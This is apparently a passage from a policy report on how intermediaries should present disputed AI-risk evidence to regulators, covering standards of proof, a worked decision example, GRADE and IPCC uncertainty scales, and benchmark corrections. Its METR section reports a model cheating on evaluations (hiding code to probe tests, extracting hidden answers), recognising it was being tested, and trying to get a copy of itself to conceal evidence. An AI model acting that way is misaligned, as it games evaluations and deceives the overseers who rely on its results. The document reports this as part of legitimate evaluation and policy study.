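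The statute largely determines how much evidence is enough. In 1976, a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol although scientists still disputed how much harm lead from exhaust fumes did. The law covered additives that "will endanger" public health, and the court held that this did not require proof of actual harm. Four years later, the Supreme Court threw out a stricter limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the workplace safety agency had not shown that exposure at the existing limit posed a significant risk. A law on AI models could produce either result, depending on how Congress worded it.

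Under this procedure, it would be risky for an intermediary to follow Makerere's practice of sending an urgent brief first and getting outside review later, because the agency usually can't defend a weak rule with evidence that arrives after the decision. The agency also has to respond to objections on the record, so a brief that left out the company's best argument would hurt the official who relied on it. Companies with large legal departments can submit long, technical comments, which agency staff have to read.

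The European and American procedures differ more at the start than in court. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines in full, including the amount. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, it said that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. But the AI Office can begin by questioning one company under an existing law, while an American agency would have to defend a general rule before it could enforce anything.

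### When an auditor examines the evidence first

Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 instead give a role to outside auditors or private verifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

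Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel discussion that covered the reasoning behind this approach. Shana Mansbach of Fathom, a think tank that promotes independent verification, argued that regulators can't keep pace with AI and that few technical experts work outside the leading companies. She proposed that governments choose the outcomes they want, such as child safety or the ability to control a system, and authorise independent organisations to test for them.

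A developer that passed would gain a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume that the company had taken proper care unless someone showed otherwise. Mansbach thinks verification could also help companies get insurance and win customers. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese specialist in AI policy, doubted that executives would seek verification without a clear economic benefit and suggested that governments could require it of companies they buy from.

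Under this arrangement, the verifier, rather than the regulator, decides how much evidence is enough. In the example, the verifier would have tested the model before the preprint appeared. The academics' result would then matter mainly as evidence against the certificate, possibly in a lawsuit after someone was harmed. An official would want to know whether the verifier had tried the same attack, for how long and with which tools.

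Verifiers would also inherit the weaknesses of existing tests. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said in the same discussion that many tests are narrow sets of questions that soon become outdated. Hibuka added that somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough, and he thought this needed democratic debate. A verifier can measure how often a driverless car crashes, but it has no democratic mandate to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

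### How much evidence should a government demand?

Officials in all these systems face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. The researchers who have argued about it most directly agree on more than their papers' titles suggest.

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, argued with 16 co-authors in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. He also wants governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older technology. In the preprint's case, the office would ask whether an attacker could do equally well with ordinary hacking tools. If so, restricting the model would achieve little, and the office might do better to help potential victims fix their systems.

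Bommasani and a larger group later put more emphasis on producing evidence. Besides the disclosure rules that the California report favoured, they want governments to encourage testing before release and monitor harm afterwards. They would legally protect researchers who break a company's terms of use to test its safeguards in good faith. They also suggest that governments agree in advance how they will respond to particular findings. For instance, the AI Office could commit now to evaluating any model that completes a certain attack without hints in an independent test. People could agree on that response even if they disagree about whether a model will ever complete the attack.

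In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating, mainly because they argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. Training a model not to insult a group of people, for example, is fairly easy, but finding the subtler associations that remain is much harder. If regulators act only on existing evidence, they will neglect the risks that nobody has had the data or the incentive to study.

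They add that an industry facing regulation benefits from calls for more research. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it is less convincing when applied to AI. The US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so the tobacco industry was denying evidence that existed. For some AI risks, such as losing control of advanced systems, much of the evidence is missing. Bommasani's larger group also mentions how tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited doubt.

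Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose, though the later work lists such ties. The ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food makers. Process rules limit how developers do it, for example by requiring documentation, as nutrition labels do for food. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

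They list 15 such goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they judged that the EU met nine fully and five partly. The only goal it did not meet was letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. They think this would matter because companies now have a reason not to write down dangers that a lawyer might later use against them.

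The two groups therefore agree that governments should get more information from companies, protect outsiders who test models, and collect reports of harm. They also roughly agree that a ban needs stronger evidence than a reporting duty. They still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is poor. Bommasani's emphasis on marginal risk puts more of that burden on people who want restrictions, while Casper and colleagues would use legal duties early to make companies show what they know.

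I think Casper and colleagues have the better argument about simple duties such as registration and incident reports. The AI Office's experience supports it. Officials had incident reports because the Act requires them, and they still had to ask how many incidents there had been. But Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of some process rules. They describe the downside of registration as practically negligible, which is plausible, but independent risk assessments would take up much of the time of the few people able to do them. Critics also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is reasonable as long as the information isn't misleading.

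### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a regulator should wait for better evidence. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real AI risk.

Suppose a regulator thinks a feature of a new model has a 0.1 probability of being hazardous. If it is hazardous, a rule adopted today would avert a loss of 500. The rule itself would cause a loss of 30, in the same units, whether or not the hazard is real. The expected net benefit of acting now is 0.1 × 500 − 30 = 20, so acting is better than doing nothing even though the hazard is probably not real.

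The regulator could instead wait for a conclusive study and adopt the rule only if the study finds a hazard. This avoids adopting a useless rule, but a fraction d of the avertable loss may occur before the study is ready. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × (500 × (1 − d) − 30), or 47 − 50d. Acting now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if d is below 0.54.

A third option is to act now and repeal the rule if the study finds no hazard. Let k be the fraction of the rule's cost that has been incurred by then and can't be recovered.

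| Choice | Value if the hazard is real (probability 0.1) | Value if it isn't (probability 0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now and keep the rule | 470 | −30 | 20 |
| Wait for the study | 470 − 500d | 0 | 47 − 50d |
| Act now and repeal the rule if there is no hazard | 470 | −30k | 47 − 27k |

Acting first with the option of repeal beats waiting when 27k is less than 50d, which means d is greater than 0.54k. If the regulator can repeal the rule after incurring only a fifth of its cost, k is 0.2 and acting first is better whenever d is above about 0.11. So a rule that is easy to undo needs much less evidence than a permanent one. This supports both Casper and colleagues' case for cheap, early process rules and Bommasani's view that policies that are hard to reverse should face a higher bar.

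The result depends heavily on the probability of a hazard. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.1, a permanent rule would have an expected value of −20, and waiting would be better however long it took. If it were 0.3, waiting would beat a permanent rule only when d was below 0.14. Two experts could agree about the loss, the cost and the delay, yet give opposite advice because one finds the preprint more convincing.

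### What faster evidence changes

Whether a regulator should wait for a study can depend on how quickly researchers can finish it. Suppose the study will take two years and people will suffer 60% of the avertable loss in that time (d = 0.6). Waiting is worth 17, while adopting even a permanent rule now has an expected value of 20, so the regulator should act now. If researchers can finish in one year and d falls to 0.3, waiting is worth 32 and the regulator should wait.

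When the regulator can repeal the rule, a faster study also reduces the amount spent on a rule that turns out to be useless. If the rule's cost builds up steadily, halving the study time might reduce k from 0.5 to 0.25. Acting first is then worth about 40 instead of 33.5, and is still better than waiting. But if companies must pay most of the cost upfront, for example to rebuild their systems, k may stay at 0.7 however quickly the study arrives. Acting first would then be worth about 28, less than the 32 from waiting one year. The official therefore needs to know when the costs occur as well as how large they are.

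The calculation also limits how much evidence can be worth. A conclusive answer today would let the regulator choose correctly at once, with an expected value of 47. Without it, the best permanent choice has an expected value of 20. The answer is therefore worth no more than 27 to the regulator, which equals the loss from a useless rule multiplied by the probability of adopting one.

An intermediary usually can't make a study finish sooner, but it can shorten the time between a finished study and a decision. If a relevant result goes unread for six months, the harm during those months counts towards d just as harm during the research does. An inconclusive brief can also be valuable, but only if it might change the choice. A regulator deciding between a permanent rule and no rule should adopt the rule whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.06, since 0.06 × 500 is 30. A brief that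 lowered the estimate from 0.1 to 0.08 would not change that decision, but one that lowered it to 0.04 would.

### What the calculation leaves out

The decision model assumes that a conclusive study will arrive. But the company may replace its AI system before researchers finish, and the two specialists might dispute the new study as they disputed the preprint. A study can also be wrong, and if it can miss a real hazard, both waiting and the plan to repeal look better in the table than they should.

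In the model, learning is also separate from acting, although Casper and colleagues' argument depends on a connection between them. A reporting rule could reduce d by producing the answer sooner. A recall might have the opposite effect if it stopped outside researchers from testing the AI model or seeing how people use it. The table also assumes that the rule works perfectly.

Repeal is probably harder than the table suggests. An American agency would have to justify it with evidence, as the seat belt case shows, and companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that burdens new competitors. Someone who expects temporary rules to become permanent should set k close to 1, which returns the threshold to its original 0.54.

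A loss of 500 also counts as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 50. Many people would want extra protection against an irreversible loss and would act at a lower probability than the calculated threshold. Others would object that the rule's cost of 30 leaves out useful products that people never get to use.

Finally, the regulator in the example can adopt a rule at any time, but the AI Office official would first have to ask the company for information or evaluate the model, and might find that the Act doesn't cover the conduct. An information request takes little effort and brings in evidence, so at that stage the official doesn't have to choose between acting and waiting to learn more.

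## How should an intermediary report findings on which researchers disagree?

An information request may get the official more test results without settling what they mean, since the two specialists could read the same logs and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Reporting only that experts disagree is accurate but gives the official nothing to act on. An intermediary has to find out what they disagree about, because some disputes end when one side sees the other's data, but no amount of data would settle others.

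### One model, three results

A measurement from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself keeps working.

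The model often cheated. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
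|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which normally falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate is 50%. If cheating on long tasks counts as success, the curve may hardly drop over the range of task lengths tested, so the 50% point lies far beyond that range. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

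METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI. From these it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

### A misleading summary and a fair one

A hurried intermediary might give the official this line:

> Independent tests show that GPT-5.6 Sol can work alone for more than 270 hours.

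This uses an estimate that METR rejected, confuses a person's working time with the model's, and leaves out the cheating. Changing the figure to 11.3 hours would follow METR's usual method but still hide the problem. The 71-hour estimate may look like a sensible compromise, but it has by far the wider of the two published intervals. A fairer summary is longer:

> METR could not reliably measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Its estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. But other evidence, including scores supplied by OpenAI, suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

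News reports can easily drop a finding's qualifications. A headline in The Decoder claimed that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheats on software tests "more than any ...". METR had reported only that the rate of cheating it detected was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same software set-up, and it thought that prompts and the wording of tasks could affect the rate. OpenAI could easily correct an official who repeated the headline in a letter to the company.

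The scoring rule also affects comparisons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. An official who saw only that figure would probably think the model was unremarkable, while one who saw only the 270-hour figure might think it was a huge advance.

### What the experts disagree about

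Sometimes experts disagree because they have seen different data. METR saw OpenAI's scores and its reports of internal incidents, so an outside researcher who hasn't seen them could reasonably be less sure that GPT-5.6 Sol is unexceptional. For the preprint, the academics have their own test runs and the company has others. The intermediary should list who has seen what and tell the official which missing records to demand. Until those records arrive, it shouldn't assume that the side with more data is right, because that side will usually be the company.

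METR based its three estimates on the same test runs but scored success by a different rule for each, so more runs of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference. The intermediary should report the result under each rule and explain which rule fits the official's question. Someone who asks whether the model can carry out long software projects should count cheating as failure, since finding the answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. For someone worried about hacking, the cheating itself is relevant, because a criminal wouldn't care how the model got past a barrier. But it is evidence that the model can exploit flaws in a test, not that it has a horizon of 270 hours. The specialists' dispute over hints in the preprint is also largely about measures.

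Experts can accept the same data and measures and still make different predictions. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to hide it. OpenAI's incident reports already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A critic could accept these facts and predict that the next model will successfully deceive its developer. The intermediary should record both predictions and ask each side what would change its mind. METR thinks traditional tests before release can't settle this question, because settling it would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

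Finally, experts may disagree because they want different things. Suppose both specialists expect the model to complete the attack in one attempt out of 20. One would restrict it because a missed danger could be disastrous, and the other would leave it alone because a false alarm would keep a useful product from the public. No test can settle that, so the official has to decide, and the wording of the brief can influence the decision. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises climate scientists to consider stating a chance both ways, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two.

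### Rating the evidence with GRADE

The official also needs to know how far to trust each finding. Many health researchers use GRADE, which has four ratings: high, moderate, low and very low certainty. A high rating means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and a very low one means that the two probably differ a lot. Reviewers rate each outcome separately. If they want one overall rating, they usually take the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

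Ratings start at high for randomised trials and at low for other studies of treatments (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering a rating: risk of bias, imprecision (too little data), inconsistency (studies with conflicting results), indirectness (a mismatch between the studies and the question) and publication bias (missing studies, often with unwelcome results). Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance if the effect is very large.

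Few AI evaluations are randomised trials or compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. Most are more like single-arm trials, in which everyone gets the treatment, and Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate those very low. Under GRADE, the preprint and the system card would therefore both rate very low as evidence on whether the model makes attackers more dangerous. Those ratings may be correct, but they don't help the official tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

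Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that practically never occur without the treatment. In a study they describe of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 were in hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. The study needed no comparison group, because hardly anyone gets a perforated bowel in a given month without the procedure. By the same reasoning, carefully recorded runs in which an AI model completes an attack with no human help could be strong evidence that it has that ability. But they wouldn't show how much risk the model adds beyond that of ordinary hacking tools.

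GRADE's idea of indirectness is useful for AI because researchers have no stable population of models to study. A doctor can usually expect next year's patients to resemble this year's, but a new version or safeguard can make an AI model behave quite differently. METR tested both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably with some safeguards removed. A brief has to say which version a result describes and whether the public can use it.

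Models may also recognise that they are in a test, much as patients in a trial may know which treatment they received. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that does this might hide an ability or look for a way to cheat, so its score could be too low or too high. Guyatt and colleagues describe a tool for assessing trials in which reviewers first check whether a safeguard against bias was missing and then whether its absence mattered. Newborn babies, for example, don't need to be unaware of their treatment. An intermediary could similarly ask whether the model recognised the test and, if so, whether that changed its behaviour.

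GRADE has no category for results that outsiders can't repeat. The nearest is publication bias, which Guyatt and colleagues suspect when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. METR's evaluation had a related problem, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can't check the unpublished scores behind METR's main judgement, and a brief should mention this next to the finding.

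Even in medicine, people apply GRADE differently. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review that counted a study as high risk if it had one serious flaw, another that required two and a third that required three. They doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. For AI, the list of reasons is therefore more useful than the final rating, and an intermediary should explain how it reached any rating it gives.

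### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a five-level confidence scale, from very low to very high, to express how well supported a finding is. The level depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). A separate likelihood scale expresses the probability of an outcome, so the IPCC can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

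| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

One advantage of this system for AI is that authors don't have to give a rating. When a finding is ambiguous or hard to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend describing the evidence and agreement without a confidence level, and explaining what the result depends on. For GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, "limited evidence, and the estimate depends on how testers score cheating" is more useful than "low confidence in 11.3 hours". Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against writing "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

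An intermediary has to be careful about what it counts as agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that the model did not meet the next threshold up, "Critical". That conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's rating but does not confirm it. METR also used OpenAI's scores, so its judgement was not fully independent. Mastrandrea and colleagues regard evidence as most robust when several independent lines agree.

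The likelihood scale is harder to apply. Because models change quickly, the success rate of last year's models may be a poor guide to next year's, and any probability will depend heavily on expert judgement. The intermediary should say in the brief whose judgement it is. It should also separate claims that depend on each other. For example, "Criminals will use this model to attack hospitals" is true only if the model can complete the attack and criminals can get hold of it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest rating a cause and its effect separately, since the effect may be almost certain if the cause is real.

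IPCC authors find the system difficult. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics accused them of applying it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

### How readers misread "likely"

Many readers don't interpret these terms as the IPCC intends. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended, so they overestimated the probability of "very unlikely" disasters and underestimated that of "very likely" ones.

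Professionals also differ in what they mean by "likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took the word to mean a probability of 50% or less. One thought it meant that eight slopes out of 100 would avalanche. An AI specialist who considers even a 10% chance of a catastrophe alarmingly high might also call it "likely".

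A table defining probability terms does little good if readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, mention an earlier survey in which participants clicked on the link to such a table only one time in eight. They showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. Average agreement between readers' interpretations and the official meanings was 32% when readers saw only words and 66% when numbers followed each term in brackets. A link to a table or a pop-up note made no substantial difference. The participants were members of the public rather than officials, but adding the numbers takes so little effort that an intermediary may as well do it.

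*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), also reports that researchers consistently criticise the use of words alone to express uncertainty. In a brief for the AI Office, an intermediary could write "unlikely (10–30%)" wherever the experts are willing to give a range. If they aren't, the intermediary should say so and leave the range out, because a number can make a guess look like a measurement.

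### Asking experts separately, and together

Structured expert elicitation can reveal how much two specialists really disagree. An organiser asks both the same precise question and records their numerical estimates and reasons before they compare answers. They answer separately first because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn.

The intermediary could phone both specialists and ask, "If someone ran this attack ten times, with two days per run and no hints, how often would the model succeed?" If they answer two and three, they nearly agree about the model and are probably arguing about how much risk to accept. If they answer zero and eight, they disagree about something a test could settle. Reporting the average, four, would be a mistake because neither specialist believes it.

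Some of the evidence on elicitation comes from a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. The organiser includes questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. Cooke and his collaborators have found that this usually works better than weighting everyone equally, though they have a stake in the method. For AI, it may be hard to write good test questions, since someone who predicts benchmark scores accurately may know little about hacking.

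If an expert still disagrees after the discussion, the brief can include a minority view. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that IPCC reports may describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. The case for including a minority view rests more on argument than on tests with officials. In laboratory experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and others found that a sincere dissenter led people to consider more possibilities, even when the dissenter was wrong. But a paragraph in a brief may not have the same effect as dissent in a small-group discussion. Companies could also use a minority view to make a solid finding look doubtful, so readers need to know how many experts hold it and whether any of them work for the developer.

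Researchers who disagree can also design a study together, agreeing in advance which results would count for each side. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a related approach in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They identified questions whose answers would matter to both, such as whether independent testers would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to that question to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

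That result is discouraging, but the preprint raises a much narrower question. The academics and the company could agree on the hints, tools and time limit and let a third party run the test. They probably couldn't finish within the official's two weeks, but the brief could propose the test. If the AI Office opened an evaluation, it could appoint independent experts to run the test.

### Should NeurIPS seek consensus on AI policy?

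Each of these methods deals with one dispute at a time. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, run a standing process for finding out what AI researchers agree on. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he thinks no other venue matches its power to bring researchers together or its reputation outside the field. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence but thinks its writers already have enough to do. He wrote the proposal before the UN created its scientific panel, which might serve part of this purpose, depending on how it reaches agreement.

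Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to resolve policy disputes, and hold debates with surveys before and after. Surveys would be especially useful to an intermediary, which often can't tell whether half the field or almost nobody agrees with a dissenting expert.

One topic he suggests is which methods count as up to date under the AI Act's testing duty. Researchers haven't agreed on this. If they did, the official could judge more easily whether the company had stopped testing too soon. Another topic is how to decide which models a law should cover, for example by the amount of computing power used to train them.

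Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that his chosen topics depend heavily on technical knowledge. The conference's links with industry are a bigger problem, because it relies heavily on industry funding, and Bommasani also mentions the make-up of its leadership. He thinks NeurIPS can handle this as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because a decision about which safety tests to trust could affect every large developer at once.

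Consensus procedures can also suppress early warnings. Bommasani acknowledges a criticism by Oppenheimer and colleagues that the IPCC's search for agreement led it to favour expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. For example, the main sea-level projections in its 2007 report left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster in future, which scientists could not yet model well. The IPCC noted this omission in the report. AI may be more prone to this problem because, as Bommasani notes, experts disagree most about extreme risks. A team that discovered a new danger might have to wait years for the field to agree with it.

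He replies that a consensus process doesn't have to produce agreement on everything. People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, found broad agreement that people should judge openly released models by their marginal risk, even though experts dispute how large that risk is. In the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also give warnings some protection by encouraging authors to report improbable outcomes with severe consequences and by allowing low-confidence findings on matters of major concern.

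This reply works for questions about methods, where waiting a year for agreement may be acceptable. It is weaker for warnings, because authors under pressure to agree may find it easier to drop a warning than to argue about its wording. NeurIPS could therefore work on which tests deserve trust without any say over who may issue a warning. The EU's scientific panel already needs a majority to send a qualified alert, so an intermediary should be free to pass on a well-documented warning from a single team, provided it states that only one team has reported the result.

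## How can advice stay current when models and tests change within months?

A brief can report a dispute fairly and still mislead an official a month later, because both models and the tests researchers run on them change. In 2026, METR corrected its best-known measurement, and OpenAI withdrew its support for two widely used coding tests. An official could have quoted the measurement or either test in a letter to a developer.

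### A correction after 11 days

On 20 February, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On 3 March, it corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains what went wrong. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task is

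1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person would need, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the test results, but its software also penalised large values of β, so the curves came out slightly too flat. Few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the strongest models. For those models, a flatter curve reaches 50% later and makes them look more capable.

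The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but other reasonable choices change it more than the mistake did. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered the estimate to nine hours, because failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

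Giving officials a range instead of a single figure saves an intermediary some work later. METR found that most reasonable alternatives stay inside its confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it, or 6 to 24 hours for a 12-hour estimate. A brief with a single figure would have needed correcting in March, but one with such a range could have been left unchanged.

METR was also running out of hard tasks. In January, it had enlarged its set by 34% and roughly doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this cut the upper limit for the older Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models to be told apart. On 8 May, METR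 noted on its list that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone comparing a November figure with a February one has to check whether the models improved or the test changed.

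### Two coding tests in five months

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

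OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full 500-problem test. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions, sometimes word for word, evidently because the models had seen them in training.

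OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor benchmark, then retracted that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit, included in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor had told the test's maintainers and received no reply. An intermediary that relied on the maintainers to report errors would have missed that warning.

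Broken tests can make a model's score too low or too high. Some of the hidden tests require a particular function name that the task never mentions, so they reject correct answers and make models look weaker. Others check too little and accept incomplete answers, which makes models look stronger. A model that saw the solutions in training will also look stronger than it is. Because the errors can go either way, an intermediary can't fix an old brief by adjusting the score by 30%. It has to look for other evidence or tell the official that the claim is no longer well supported.

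### How living evidence works

Health researchers can keep up with changing evidence through living evidence syntheses, which are reviews they update as new studies appear. The World Health Organization used living guidelines for COVID-19 drugs. It advised against the antiviral remdesivir in November 2020, then recommended it for some patients in 2022 after more trial results came out.

The reviewers first set the question and the kinds of study that count, so that nobody can quietly change the criteria after an unwelcome result. They then repeat the search on a schedule. A monthly search may be enough for drug trials, but a weekly one would make more sense for the disputed preprint. It would have to cover system cards, company blogs and test update logs as well as papers.

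An official searching METR's log can easily miss a correction. Of the eight entries between 3 February and 8 May, six added new measurements, one announced the page, and one included a single line saying that METR had corrected a mistake. The official also can't count on a new measurement arriving in time, since METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a model.

Someone then screens each new item against the criteria and appraises those that pass, much as in a rapid review but with a few documents at a time.

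Deciding whether a new result changes the conclusion is harder. The reviewers should write down a rule before the results come in, because otherwise they may find reasons to keep the answer they already published. For the preprint, the rule might be that the brief will change if an independent team runs the attack 30 times without hints and the model never succeeds. Even then, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence, so the new version could say that the model rarely completes the attack unaided, but not that it can't.

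Frequent checking also produces false alarms. When no effect exists, a researcher who tests once at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If the researcher repeats the test after each of five equal batches of data, the chance rises to about 14%. A service that reconsiders its conclusion every week should therefore require stronger evidence to change it than it would in a single review.

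When the conclusion does change, the service gives the brief a new version number and date. It keeps the old version because an official may later have to show what the evidence looked like on the day of the decision.

The service also has to tell everyone who received an earlier version of a brief. Public warnings help. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes models' scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the test "Flawed". But an official who copied a score into a memo in January is unlikely to look at the page again, so the service should send that official a notice stating which sentence of the old brief no longer holds.

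### A proposed label for AI evidence briefs

A service can't keep updating every brief indefinitely, so it should state on each one when readers should stop relying on it. The proposed label below uses hypothetical entries for the disputed preprint.

| Item on the label | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, 12 January |
| Models tested | The version on sale in November, with its normal safeguards |
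| Dates of testing | Academics: November. Developer: August, before release |
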